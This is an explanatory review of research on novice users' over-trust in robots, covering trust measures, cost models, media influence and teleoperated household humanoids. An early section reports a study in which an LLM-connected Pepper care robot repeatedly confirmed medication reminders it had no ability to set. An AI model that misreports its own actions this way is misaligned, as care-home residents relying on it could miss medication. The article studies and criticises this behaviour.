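# Over-trust and Unrealistic Expectations of AI-enabled Robots among Novice Users

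## What over-trust in a robot is and how it is measured

Over-trust in a robot is trust that exceeds what the robot can do in the situation at hand. The opposite error, under-trust, is trust that falls short of what the robot can do. The idea of over-trust comes from older research on autopilots and factory automation, and researchers in human-robot interaction later adopted it. It matters especially for novice users, because they have to judge a robot before they have seen it succeed or fail. Novice users are people with little or no direct experience of the kind of robot they are using, whatever their other technical skills.

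Pepper is a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall with a tablet on its chest, and care homes can buy software that connects it to ChatGPT. A resident meeting it for the first time might well ask it to remind her to take her pills. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide (2024), in *Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns*, tested that request on a Pepper running a commercial care app that had no reminder function. Four testers, whose experience with the system ranged from minimal to advanced, made 154 direct requests that ran to completion. Each time, the robot said it could set a reminder and confirmed one for two hours later. In another 40 conversations, the testers played a care-home resident finding out what the robot could do. Of the 36 that finished without a crash, 28 ended with the robot confirming a reminder it could not deliver.

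### Expectation, trust and reliance

A real resident might believe all of this and still keep her alarm clock. The robot's perceived capability is what she thinks it can do, whether or not she is right, such as her belief that Pepper can remind her. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable, a definition robot researchers still use. Reliance is what she then does, such as throwing away the paper schedule on her fridge.

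Lee and See connect the three through a sequence they borrow from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, between a person's beliefs about the machine and her intention to rely on it. Trust only partly determines reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, so someone who doubts a machine may still hand control to it because she doubts herself more.

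This is why a person can expect too much of a robot without trusting it too much. The resident may be quite wrong about what Pepper can do and still refuse to depend on it, because she fears missing a heart pill more than she dislikes having a second alarm. Expectations can also go unmet when little is at risk. In *Older adults’ communication with an interactive humanoid robot*, 20 older people met Pepper. Seven had expected a real dialogue, in which each side responds to the other, and 15 reported that they had not had one. This is an expectation gap, the difference between what a person expects of a robot before use and what it then does. But a stilted chat carries little risk, so it involves hardly any trust in Lee and See's sense.

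Researchers do not fully agree on where over-trust begins. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, presents a research agenda drawn up after a 2020 workshop of 25 people from robotics, law, philosophy and other fields. The participants struggled to find necessary and sufficient conditions for over-trust. They settled on situations where a robot's expected performance exceeds its actual limits. This would include the disappointed Pepper visitors, but the participants also considered reliance paramount. Wagner and colleagues, whom the paper quotes, instead define over-trust in terms of risk. By their definition, a person over-trusts a robot when she misunderstands the risk of an action because she underestimates the loss if the robot fails, the chance that it will fail, or both.

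Over-trust also differs from complacency, which is a lapse of attention to a system that still needs watching. According to Aroyo and colleagues, an over-trusting person actively assumes that the system can do more than it can. The two often occur together, and an observer who sees only that a person isn't watching the robot cannot tell them apart.

### What a wrong estimate costs

The definition by Wagner and colleagues has the practical merit that one can calculate with it. Suppose a robot succeeds at some task 80% of the time. Checking its work costs the user 1, in whatever unit of time or effort one likes, and always prevents the loss. A failure that nobody notices costs 20. If the success rate is $p$, leaving the robot unchecked costs $(1-p)\times 20$ on average, so checking pays whenever

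$$(1-p)\times 20 > 1, \quad\text{that is, whenever } p < 0.95.$$

A user who believes that the robot succeeds 97% of the time expects to lose an average of 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 by not checking. That is less than the 1 she would lose by checking every time, so she leaves the robot alone. But the robot actually fails 20% of the time, so her average loss is 0.20 × 20 = 4.

Under-trust wastes effort. Suppose the robot succeeds 99% of the time but the user believes it succeeds only 90% of the time. She expects an average loss of 2 if she doesn't check the robot, so she spends 1 on a check each time, but each check actually prevents an average loss of only 0.2.

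Underestimating the loss from a failure has the same effect as underestimating its probability. A user who knows that the robot fails one time in five, but thinks the loss from a failure is 4, expects to lose 0.8 and skips the check. The "or both" in the definition matters because two errors can together lead a user to skip the check when neither would alone. For example, a user who believes the success rate is 90% and the loss is 8 also expects to lose 0.8 and does not check. With only one of these errors, she would have checked, because her expected loss would have been 2 (a 90% success rate with the true loss of 20) or 1.6 (the true 80% rate with a loss of 8).

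| Case | Success rate: true / believed | Cost of a failure: true / believed | User's choice | Average cost to user | Cost of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust, chance misjudged | 80% / 97% | 20 / 20 | No check | 4 | 1 |
| Over-trust, loss misjudged | 80% / 80% | 20 / 4 | No check | 4 | 1 |
| Over-trust, both misjudged | 80% / 90% | 20 / 8 | No check | 4 | 1 |
| Robot overrated, reliance sound | 80% / 90% | 20 / 20 | Check | 1 | 1 |
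| Under-trust | 99% / 90% | 20 / 20 | Check | 1 | 0.2 |

The fourth case is the cautious resident again. She overrates the robot by ten percentage points but loses nothing, because her estimate is on the same side of 95% as the robot's true reliability. These calculations are simplified. Real checks miss things, few people know how much harm a failure would do them, and the harm from a wrong dose of medicine can't be measured in minutes.

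Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the robot's real ability, and also the process of improving that match. Lee and See add that trust should distinguish finely enough between levels of ability and between functions. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each failure. In the first, a user trusts a robot equally whether it grasps objects successfully 60% or 90% of the time, which Lee and See would call poor resolution. If the loss from a failure is 5 instead of 20, checking is worthwhile when the success rate is below 80%, so a user who treats the two rates alike will either skip needed checks at 60% or check unnecessarily at 90%. In the second, a user sees a robot grasp reliably and assumes that it will also hand things over safely. This is poor specificity, because the user extends trust based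 on one function to the whole robot. Users could easily make this mistake with the care-home Pepper, which can talk about reminders but cannot set them.

### What questionnaires, ratings and behaviour each capture

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, and they rely on self-reports even to identify novices. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), for instance, describes a trial with 18 people aged 74 to 90 from an independent living community. Sixteen reported no experience with autonomous robots, and the other two rated theirs at 2 and 3 on a five-point scale. Such a question identifies who has experience with robots but doesn't measure what novices already believe about them.

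*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) divides measures of trust into questionnaires, observed behaviour and bodily signals such as heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements. Bodily signals are hard to interpret because a fast pulse may mean distrust or excitement. Most of the evidence on novices comes from questionnaires and observed behaviour.

The trust questionnaire in *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) has only four statements, including "I can trust the robot system" and "The robot system is reliable", which people rate from 1 to 7. The trust score is the plain average of these ratings. It reflects a general attitude to robotic systems. The statements don't specify a task or what is at stake, so someone who scores 6 might be thinking of a vacuum cleaner or a surgical arm.

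The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, or MDMT, takes the question apart. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, explain how they derived its current version from the way people themselves group words. Ninety-two participants sorted 41 trust-related terms into anything from two to six unlabelled bins. Some 74% of them used four or more, although fewer would have been less work, and the groupings pointed to five dimensions. Each dimension has four items, which *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists in full:

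- Reliable: reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent
- Competent: competent, skilled, capable, meticulous
- Ethical: ethical, principled, moral, has integrity
- Transparent: transparent, genuine, sincere, candid
- Benevolent: benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill

The reliable and competent items make up performance trust, and the other twelve make up moral trust. Respondents can mark any item "Does Not Fit" instead of rating it with a number.

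That option partly addresses an objection from sociology. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, argue that trust between people is a mutual commitment that creates obligations on both sides, requires submitting to the other's judgement, and exposes the truster to betrayal. In their view, a robot can disappoint people because it malfunctions or because they overestimated it, but it cannot betray them because it has no self-interest. Researchers who believe they are studying trust in robots may therefore be studying reliance on a tool. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide disagree in the case of their Pepper robot. Following the philosopher John Danaher, they call its false assurance a kind of betrayal, because care relationships carry norms of honesty and loyalty. The dispute matters little for the resident's pills, since the dose is missed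 either way, but it matters more for questionnaire items about whether a robot is sincere. Malle and Ullman report that simpler robots receive more "Does Not Fit" answers, especially on the moral items, so many respondents seem to share the sociologists' doubt about such robots. Wacquez and colleagues concede that people do project such norms onto robots and can react to a breach much as they would with a human.

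It is uncertain how much the five separate scores add. Malle and Ullman find that they correlate strongly, often above 0.5, and that statistical analysis of the ratings typically yields only two factors. But they also cite an experiment in which learning of an agent's kindness changed the benevolence score more than the others. In such tests, participants read a sentence about a robot's behaviour, rated the robot, then read something new and rated it again. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that a scale validated this way may not work reliably when people deal with an actual robot. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports a small laboratory study in which participants met a 32-centimetre humanoid controlled by a hidden operator. After the robot deliberately violated their trust, moral trust fell sharply (p = 0.003)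 while performance trust showed no significant change (p = 0.07). However, technical faults had cut the sample from 24 people to 14, so the non-significant result is weak evidence that performance trust held steady.

*Sensitivity of trust scales in the face of errors* (2022) compared the MDMT with another validated questionnaire and with a single question in a simulated COVID-19 triage, and found all three equally sensitive to changes in trust. This suggests that one question is enough to detect a drop in trust in scenarios with a distinct break, although it cannot show which part of trust dropped.

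Ratings of perceived capability measure what people think a robot can do, rather than their attitude toward it. For example, people might rate whether it can hear them from the next room, or how many times in a hundred it will succeed. These ratings come closest to the "believed rate" in the worked example, but other things affect them too. In *Freedom comes at a cost?*, people were less confident about having a conversation with a robot after trying it than before. This was partly because the robot did not seem to notice when the exchange had gone wrong, and partly because participants described feeling awkward, as if they had made a mistake in front of someone. A drop in such a rating therefore only partly reflects how capable people think the robot is.

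Behaviour looks like the firmer evidence because it leads to the loss, but it can have causes other than trust. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) counted how often people checked on an imaginary pet-feeding robot. They treat the decision to use a system as a proxy for trust and acknowledge that this proxy is weak. A driver may ignore a red warning light out of habit, without having considered whether the car is trustworthy. Participants in experiments may also respond to demand characteristics, features of the set-up that lead them to do what they think the researchers want. Someone who follows an evacuation robot down the wrong corridor may trust the robot or the university that put it there.

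People's attitudes towards a robot and their actions can therefore differ within one study. Aroyo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot's erratic behaviour lowered people's ratings of its reliability and trustworthiness but did not affect their willingness to carry out its odd requests. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports a weaker example from an online experiment in which 34 people had a robot partner and 33 had a human one. The robot scored higher than the human on average reliance (0.28 against 0.22) and on the MDMT (3.87 against 3.31), but lower on the trust ratings people gave during the task (3.30 against 3.66). Each of these differences is smaller than two standard errors, so chance could explain all of them. Still, which partner seemed more trusted depended on the measure used.

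### Why calibration needs the robot's true ability

All of these instruments describe the person, but over-trust also depends on how reliable the robot is. A trust score of 6 out of 7 is over-trust in a robot that fails one time in five at a dangerous task, and may be under-trust in one that hardly ever fails. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* that human trust depends on the person and the context as well as the robot, so neither trust nor trustworthiness can serve as a measure of the other. Likewise, a user who never checks the robot's work looks the same on video whether the robot succeeds 80% of the time, when not checking is a mistake, or 99% of the time, when it is sensible.

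Pagliarani and colleagues propose measuring a user's estimate of the robot's capability and its actual capability in the same units. Researchers ask users to estimate a specific limit, such as the robot's success rate or sensing range, and subtract the value found by testing. In the worked example, the over-trusting user's gap is 97 − 80 = +17 points and the under-trusting user's is 90 − 99 = −9. Pagliarani and colleagues want over- and underestimates reported separately, which avoids a misleading average: if half the users in a group are 17 points too high and half are 17 points too low, the average gap is zero even though no one is well calibrated. They also ask researchers to record behaviour in the same sessions, including how often people intervene and how often they avoid the robot needlessly. The gap alone would not identify a cautious user who overrates the robot but still checks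 it.

The robot's true ability, which is subtracted from the user's belief, is often hard to measure. Pepper's reminders are an easy case because the function did not exist, so any belief above zero was too high. Most abilities are a matter of degree, and real-world trials tend to be few. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) reports six trials per task for a robot that works alongside a person, with no failures at emptying a package into a bowl and two at assembling a toy car. A robot with a true success rate of 80% completes six trials without failure about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). An observer therefore cannot tell from six straight successes whether the robot belongs above or below the 95% line, and a user who concludes from them that checking is pointless has made an understandable mistake.

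A robot's actual performance also changes over time. Pagliarani and colleagues note that its learned behaviour may improve while the user still judges it by the first demonstration, and that its hardware may wear out while the user's confidence grows with every uneventful day. The gap between expectation and performance measured at a first meeting may therefore have closed or reversed some months later.

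## What people learn about robots from films, news and earlier contact

People usually have some idea of what a robot can do before they meet one. One participant in *Older adults’ communication with an interactive humanoid robot* had expected a real dialogue with Pepper. When interviewers asked why, he suggested that the idea came from a book he had recently read.

Uncertainty reduction theory helps explain why a book could matter so much. Charles Berger and Richard Calabrese published it in 1975 as a theory of first conversations between strangers. Each person wants to predict what the other will do, so each looks for information. When they have little information, people rely on categories. Someone who learns that a stranger is a nurse, for example, assumes likely manners, opinions and reactions without having seen any of them. Applying the theory to robots also requires assuming that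 people treat a talking machine enough like a person to want to predict what it will do in the same way. If they do, a social robot (one built to interact with people by following human social conventions) is hard to predict because it is an appliance that behaves as if it were alive. A novice has few real robots to compare it with, so she compares it with robots from stories and reports, which leave her feeling better prepared even when they are unreliable.

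*Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (Riek, Adams and Robinson, 2011) cites an earlier survey in which only half the respondents had had any contact with real robots, while more than two-thirds had seen robots on television and 65% had seen them in films. The robots people bought at the time were mostly vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers and toys, and owning one of those teaches a person little about humanoids. According to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), analyses of large media collections show that news coverage has shifted from presenting robots as purely industrial machines to presenting them as assistive and social devices, in a largely positive tone.

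### Film robots and expected abilities

In *Fictional robots as a data source in HRI research* (HRI is human-robot interaction), Kriz, Ferro and colleagues (2010) compared the robots in 12 films with what students expected of real robots. The film robots consistently thought like people, and the students also had high expectations of real robots' thinking, though not of their social skills. This similarity suggests that films may have influenced the students' expectations, but they could have got the same idea from computers, which had been beating people at chess for over a decade.

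A 2019 study by two psychologists at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany began with interviews of 13 students aged 20 to 31. The psychologists asked the students first what they expected of social robots and then what they would like, because earlier surveys had tended to mix the two. Twelve expected help with housework, and twelve said a robot would have no will or consciousness of its own. Yet three said elsewhere in the interview that robots would have these things, so at least two people gave both answers. About half wanted a robot to have empathy, but eight of the 13 did not expect it. Only three had met a social robot, while nine referred to robot films and seven mentioned a fear of robots rising against humans.

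The psychologists concluded that films had shaped these expectations, since the students named no other source. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because people may mention a film as a convenient way to describe an idea, without believing that real robots resemble the one on screen.

The two researchers then surveyed 433 adults online. The sample was young (29 on average), 71% female and well educated. About 61% had had contact with a robot vacuum cleaner or lawn mower, but only 10.6% with a social robot. Just over half had seen a report or similar programme about social robots. The average respondent knew seven of the 16 films and series listed and remembered about nine of the 25 robot characters in them.

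Respondents rated 30 statements about what robots can do, such as "Robots are able to feel pain", from 1 to 5. They also estimated how many years robots would take to become more intelligent than humans, and 43.2% said it would never happen. The others gave an average of 63 years, with a standard deviation of 177 years. A few very large estimates must have pulled the average up, so it is a poor guide to what a typical respondent thought.

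The researchers did not compare any rating with a real robot's tested ability, so their results can show which people believe robots can do more, but not how much any of them overestimates a particular robot.

### From experience to belief to expectation

To see how these answers are related, the Duisburg-Essen researchers fitted a path model, a set of linked regressions that estimates how strongly one factor is associated with the next while holding others constant. The model begins with experience of robots, which combines contact with real robots, reports seen and fictional robots remembered, with the reports and fictional robots contributing most. In the model, experience leads to believed skills, based on ratings of what robots can do, and believed skills lead to general expectations, such as using a robot as a fitness coach one day or seeing humanoids become part of daily life.

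The strength of each link is given in standard deviations. If two people are equally keen on technology and feel equally competent with it, but one has one standard deviation more experience, the model predicts that the more experienced person will score 0.36 standard deviations higher on believed skills. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the distance from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile. The link between believed skills and general expectations is stronger. A difference of one standard deviation in believed skills goes with a difference of 0.60 standard deviations in general expectations.

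The indirect effect of experience on general expectations, calculated by multiplying the two links, was an estimated 0.20. The remaining direct link was 0.14 and could be due to chance (p = 0.11). If the model's causal assumptions are correct, films and reports lead people to expect robots in their lives mainly by making robots seem more capable.

Enthusiasm for technology and felt competence with it had opposite effects on believed skills. The researchers measured enthusiasm with statements like "I enjoy trying an electronic device", and felt competence with statements about coping or feeling helpless with technical devices. Both kinds of people had more experience of robots, mostly through media, and this raised their estimates a little. The total effect adds that indirect route to the direct one:

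| Trait | Direct link to believed skills | Link through experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasm for technology | +0.20 | 0.39 × 0.36 ≈ +0.14 | +0.34 |
| Felt competence with technology | −0.17 | 0.19 × 0.36 ≈ +0.07 | −0.10 |

The researchers suggest that enthusiasts think about which abilities would be exciting, while people who feel in control of their devices have a better sense of what is realistic. The survey can't test that explanation. But if the pattern holds for purchases, the keenest early buyers would also tend to have the highest estimates of what a robot can do, which is a problem for anyone selling a first home robot. Being good with gadgets would only partly protect buyers from overestimating the robot, since many skilled users are also enthusiasts.

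### Can a film change what people believe?

The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot establish causes. Nobody assigned the 433 respondents to watch anything, and people who already think robots are capable may seek out films about them. A third factor may also produce both the experience and the belief. The model adjusts for enthusiasm and felt competence, but only as well as a short questionnaire can measure them. Respondents also recalled film robots before they rated real ones, so the earlier question may have brought R2-D2 to mind and influenced their ratings.

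Newer statistical methods don't remove the difficulty. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) compares German and Japanese participants using a causal-discovery algorithm, which infers a likely order of causes from the shape of survey data. In both countries, the algorithm placed experience with robots before feelings about robots and expected interactions. Experience affected acceptance of robots in public only indirectly, through the other factors. Its effect was also indirect in the German path model. But such algorithms assume that no unmeasured factor influences two of the measured ones, and a general interest in technology that the questionnaire missed would break that assumption.

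An experiment can establish the direction of cause between the things it measures. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length films from 2012. Twenty-nine saw *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and the humanlike robot that looks after him. The other 27 saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which is also near-future science fiction but is not about robots. Both groups were equally absorbed in their film. Afterwards the students rated how clear an idea they had of care robots, how well such robots fitted their own principles, and whether they would use one.

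The robot film raised the clarity ratings by a full point on a five-point scale. About two weeks later the difference was still 0.97, so the effect was more than a passing mood. Willingness to use a robot hardly changed. The difference was 0.16 of a point with a standard error of 0.25, which is compatible with anything from a small drop to a rise of more than half a point.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless report an indirect effect on willingness. Students with a clearer concept felt that care robots fitted their principles better, and those students were more willing to use one. However, the experimenters randomly assigned only the film, not the clarity of students' concepts or their principles, so the links between concept, principles and willingness are correlations with the same weakness as those in a survey. The researchers suggest that greater clarity might also make some people less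 willing, which would explain why the overall effect was so small.

Appel and colleagues measured whether the students felt they had a clear concept, not whether it was accurate, so the results are limited evidence about over-trust. The students rated statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people". A student who had just watched a robot cook and clean for Frank could agree with that whether or not any real robot can do those chores. Still, a clear concept taken from a fictional robot could be worse for calibration than a vague one, because people who know they are unsure have more reason to ask what real robots can do.

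Studies outside robotics give more direct evidence that stories can plant false beliefs. Appel and colleagues describe experiments in which people read fiction containing both true and false information, then used both kinds to answer a quiz about the real world. Rapp and colleagues found that readers also used such information when it came from a fantasy story, but less often than when the story had an everyday setting. People seem to keep fantastic stories partly separate from what they know about the world. If so, a film like *Robot and Frank*, which shows a robot doing chores in an ordinary house, might mislead people about robots more than a space opera would, though none of these studies tested that.

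### Fear, liking and believed ability

Researchers often ask whether science fiction makes people afraid of robots. A person can fear a robot, like it and overrate it in any combination, and findings differ depending on which of these a study measured.

Riek and colleagues asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and gave them a standard questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots. People who had seen more of the films, whether the robots in them were hostile or friendly, had less negative attitudes (r = −0.281). The correlation accounts for about 8% of the variation between people. Three films with sympathetic robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, each had a small separate association with less negative attitudes, and no film with a hostile robot was associated with significantly worse ones. But 132 of the respondents were attending an immersive screening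 of *Blade Runner* in London, and the researchers acknowledge that people who enjoy science fiction probably like the idea of robots to begin with.

In the Duisburg-Essen survey, people who remembered more robots that they saw as negative, such as the Terminator or HAL 9000, were more likely to expect robots to break free and threaten humanity (a coefficient of 0.28). However, all the film, news and contact measures together explained only 5% of the differences in this fear. Remembering hostile robots did not significantly predict general unease about humanoids, but people who were more enthusiastic about technology felt clearly less uneasy (−0.32). The researchers also tried a path model for fear like the one for expectations, but rejected it because it fitted the data badly.

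A film could make someone expect a robot uprising in a hundred years without making her nervous of the robot in the hospital lobby. People who fear robots can still think highly of their abilities. A robot would need far more understanding to plan a revolt than to fetch towels, and a person who worries about a revolt may well assume that the robot fetching towels understands her.

Friendly images of robots do not guarantee that people will accept them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes Japanese visual media in which robots and people often turn their attention to the same thing, and contrasts these with more confrontational Western images. Yet in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, the German participants were more willing than the Japanese to tolerate autonomous robots in public.

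### Science fiction after ChatGPT

Most of this evidence predates the chatbots that now give millions of people daily experience of AI. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed Budapest students who were not studying science or engineering, 30 before that change, in 2021–22, and another 30 after it, in 2024–25. The interviewers asked them to imagine a very good and a very bad future with AI and robots and, separately, to say what they thought would really happen.

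Fifty of the 60 participants brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, though seven of those eight had referred to it. It also influenced people who avoid the genre. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

People can draw on a story without believing it. Only two students thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. The usual view was that films exaggerate a real problem and that anything so extreme was 100 or 200 years away. A few students reacted against the pessimism of these stories and became more hopeful about AI. This is another reason not to assume that the seven mentions of a robot revolt in the German interviews came from people who expect one. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of English-language research up to 2025,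 also describes the effect on lay people as complex and dependent on context.

The students were less sceptical about pleasant futures. They imagined robots that wash the dishes, cook and clean, and many thought such things achievable. Few of these images came from films. One student reasoned from robot vacuum cleaners and voice-controlled homes to a house where everything runs by itself. This may be the more consequential error for novice users, who have long been told that the Terminator is fiction but not that loading a dishwasher is much harder for a robot than vacuuming a flat floor. Company videos also make household robots seem achievable by presenting them as real products.

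Between the two waves, students began to draw on personal experience as well as films for their ideas about AI. Students in 2021–22 had mostly used simple assistants such as Siri, which several did not count as real AI. By 2024–25, many had used ChatGPT or an image generator and reasoned from that experience. Using these tools convinced some students that films exaggerate, while others thought the films might be partly right, since a machine could already converse so well. In the first wave, students often assumed that AI would not produce genuine art for the foreseeable future, but few still assumed this by the second.

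The two waves involved different students, all young and educated, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that figures from 2019, such as the 43.2% who never expected robots to become more intelligent than humans, may be out of date. It also makes "novice" harder to define. Someone who has never used a robot arm may have talked to a chatbot every day for two years. If the arm speaks as fluently as the chatbot, she may judge it by her opinion of the chatbot.

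### What a real meeting changes

The Duisburg-Essen model combines contact with real robots and exposure to fictional ones into a single variable called experience. This is statistically convenient, and there was perhaps little choice because so few respondents had met a social robot. But it assumes that both affect beliefs in the same direction. The researchers think that people who meet a real robot notice how far it falls short of the films, which suggests otherwise. Their only sign of this was that people with more contact had slightly fewer fears of a robot threat, and that link was not quite significant (p = 0.064).

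In her doctoral thesis at the University of Skövde in Sweden, *What did you expect?* (2024), Julia Rosén found that previous experience strongly affects what people expect of a social robot, and that people who have dealt with robots directly have different expectations than people who know them only indirectly. Users also see the same robot as both human-like and machine-like, which fits the difficulty of categorising it. Two people who meet the same Pepper robot in the same room can therefore have quite different encounters. Rosén warns researchers that if one group in an experiment happens to include more people who have met robots before, a difference between the groups may come from their expectations rather than from what the experimenter changed.

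People's views of robots can change before, during and after an interaction, but many studies measure them only once, Rosén explains in *What do you expect from a social robot?* (2024), a University of Skövde article for general readers. Rosén's framework instead follows expectations over time. A single questionnaire after an interaction can't distinguish a user who expected little and got it from one who expected a great deal and was disappointed. The disappointed user may stop using the robot altogether, even for things it does well. Rosén sees this disappointment as a practical problem caused by the expectation gap, and if the robot is useful, over-expectation would have turned into under-trust.

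Direct contact with a robot can lower people's expectations, but it can also raise their trust. The people in *Freedom comes at a cost?* became less confident about conversing with a robot once they had tried it. In *Getting to know Pepper*, Rossi, Holthaus and colleagues (2018) had secondary school pupils watch a video demonstration of Pepper, interact with it live and carry out a programming task, and asked them to rate their trust after each. The ratings rose after every session, across several domains. Rossi and colleagues conclude that people trust a robot more as they become more aware of what it can do.

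The two results are compatible because the first concerns what people thought they could do with a robot and the second concerns how far they trusted it. A pupil might learn that Pepper understands less than she had assumed and still trust it more because it now seems predictable and harmless. What happens during the encounter also matters, since she has reason to raise her estimate of the robot's abilities after a smooth demonstration and to lower it after a conversation that breaks down. The ratings alone cannot show whether the pupils' trust became better calibrated to those abilities.

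## What company videos show and what robots do in homes

Most people can see a household humanoid only on video. 1X, a Norwegian-American company, launched its home robot NEO in October 2025. A year later, Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) put the company's post of the launch video on X at 69 million impressions. An impression means only that the post appeared on a screen, but very few of those viewers can have seen such a robot in person. Tau Robotics, which sends humanoids to clean homes in San Francisco, had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026).

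### Household robots at the end of 2026

Tau's robots are about 1.4 metres tall, with claws for hands. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, Frandino's October 2026 report for Reuters, describes the company's San Francisco service as a bet that humanoids can cope with cluttered homes, where earlier automation struggled. The service opened in late July to invited households at $30 an hour. A technician in virtual-reality goggles sees through the robot's cameras and steers it from elsewhere, while AI handles part of the movement. This is teleoperation, the full or partial control of a robot by a person at a distance.

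Tau's founders have given different accounts of what its robot does on its own. In August the chief executive, Alexander Koch, said in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that it could not walk upstairs and that mostly humans directed where it vacuumed. In November his cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl said it could vacuum and mop without human help. The software may have improved in those three months, or Weinzierl may have meant that the robot vacuums by itself once a person has chosen the spot. Neither founder gave a success rate.

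An MIT Technology Review reporter booked a cleaning without at first identifying as a journalist. According to Newsroom America, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. A second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. When a robot stalls, a customer cannot tell whether its AI, its motors or the remote operator's computer has failed. NEO also depends on a connection. Scholastic reports that it struggled with a refrigerator door when the Wi-Fi flickered and that it might drop a cup even with a technician in control.

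The operator is also responsible for safety. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that humanoids are heavy, can fall, and may thrash about and hit someone while getting up. Tau relies on its technicians to keep people and robots apart, and they can make a robot lie down on the floor if something goes wrong. A parent who assumes that the robot itself watches out for her toddler is mistaken, because that protection comes from the technician. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that Tau also requires an adult to stay home for the whole visit and that its robots do not handle medication or cash.

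In Beijing and Shenzhen, an X Square robot works alongside a human cleaner for 149 yuan ($22) per three-hour session. An engineer helps it into the flat, where its AI uses cameras to find areas to tidy. The cleaner in AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026) still did the kitchen and windows, and found that the robot reduced her workload "a bit". AFP regards such services largely as a way for companies to gather data.

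NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month. When it launched, Fortune (2025) reported that customers would schedule chores in an app and a remote operator would carry them out. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected the first robots to reach American homes at the end of 2026, with operators controlling them at first. 1X had by then given NEO new hands with a sense of touch, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, pointed out that good hands alone do not make a robot reliable at chores. NEO still needed an operator for most tasks in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Humanoid Robot Hype Outpaces Lab Reality* (2026), which summarizes another MIT Technology Review article.

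### From camera image to movement

The most advanced of these robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. *Helix*, from the American humanoid maker Figure, describes the company's two-part model. The slow part condenses the images and an instruction, such as "fold the towel", into numbers that represent the scene and the goal. The fast part combines those numbers with the latest sensor readings and sets the robot's next movement, 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version, in which the fast part also takes in touch at the fingertips and the position of the body, and controls every joint from the legs to the fingers. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* explains that engineers train such models on demonstrations, many of them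 recorded while a person steers a robot. The engineers adjust the network until its movements match the demonstrator's.

The network therefore does best when a new scene resembles the ones in its demonstrations. With a lower bed or a stiffer towel, its first movement may be slightly off. That leaves the hand in a position that no demonstration covered, so the next movement is likely to be worse. *π0.5* (2025), from the start-up Physical Intelligence, calls handling unfamiliar scenes the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity. A person who folds towels neatly at home can almost certainly fold them in a neighbour's house too, but a viewer who assumes the same of a robot will often be wrong.

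In September 2026, Figure tested its newest model, Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data, and published the results. The robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. According to 腾讯科技's Chinese report *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, tidying counted only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, with no partial credit, and any human intervention for safety made the trial a failure. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, as 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports. A version with the same hardware and chore data, but without prior training on a large collection of human behaviour, succeeded in 9% of trials.

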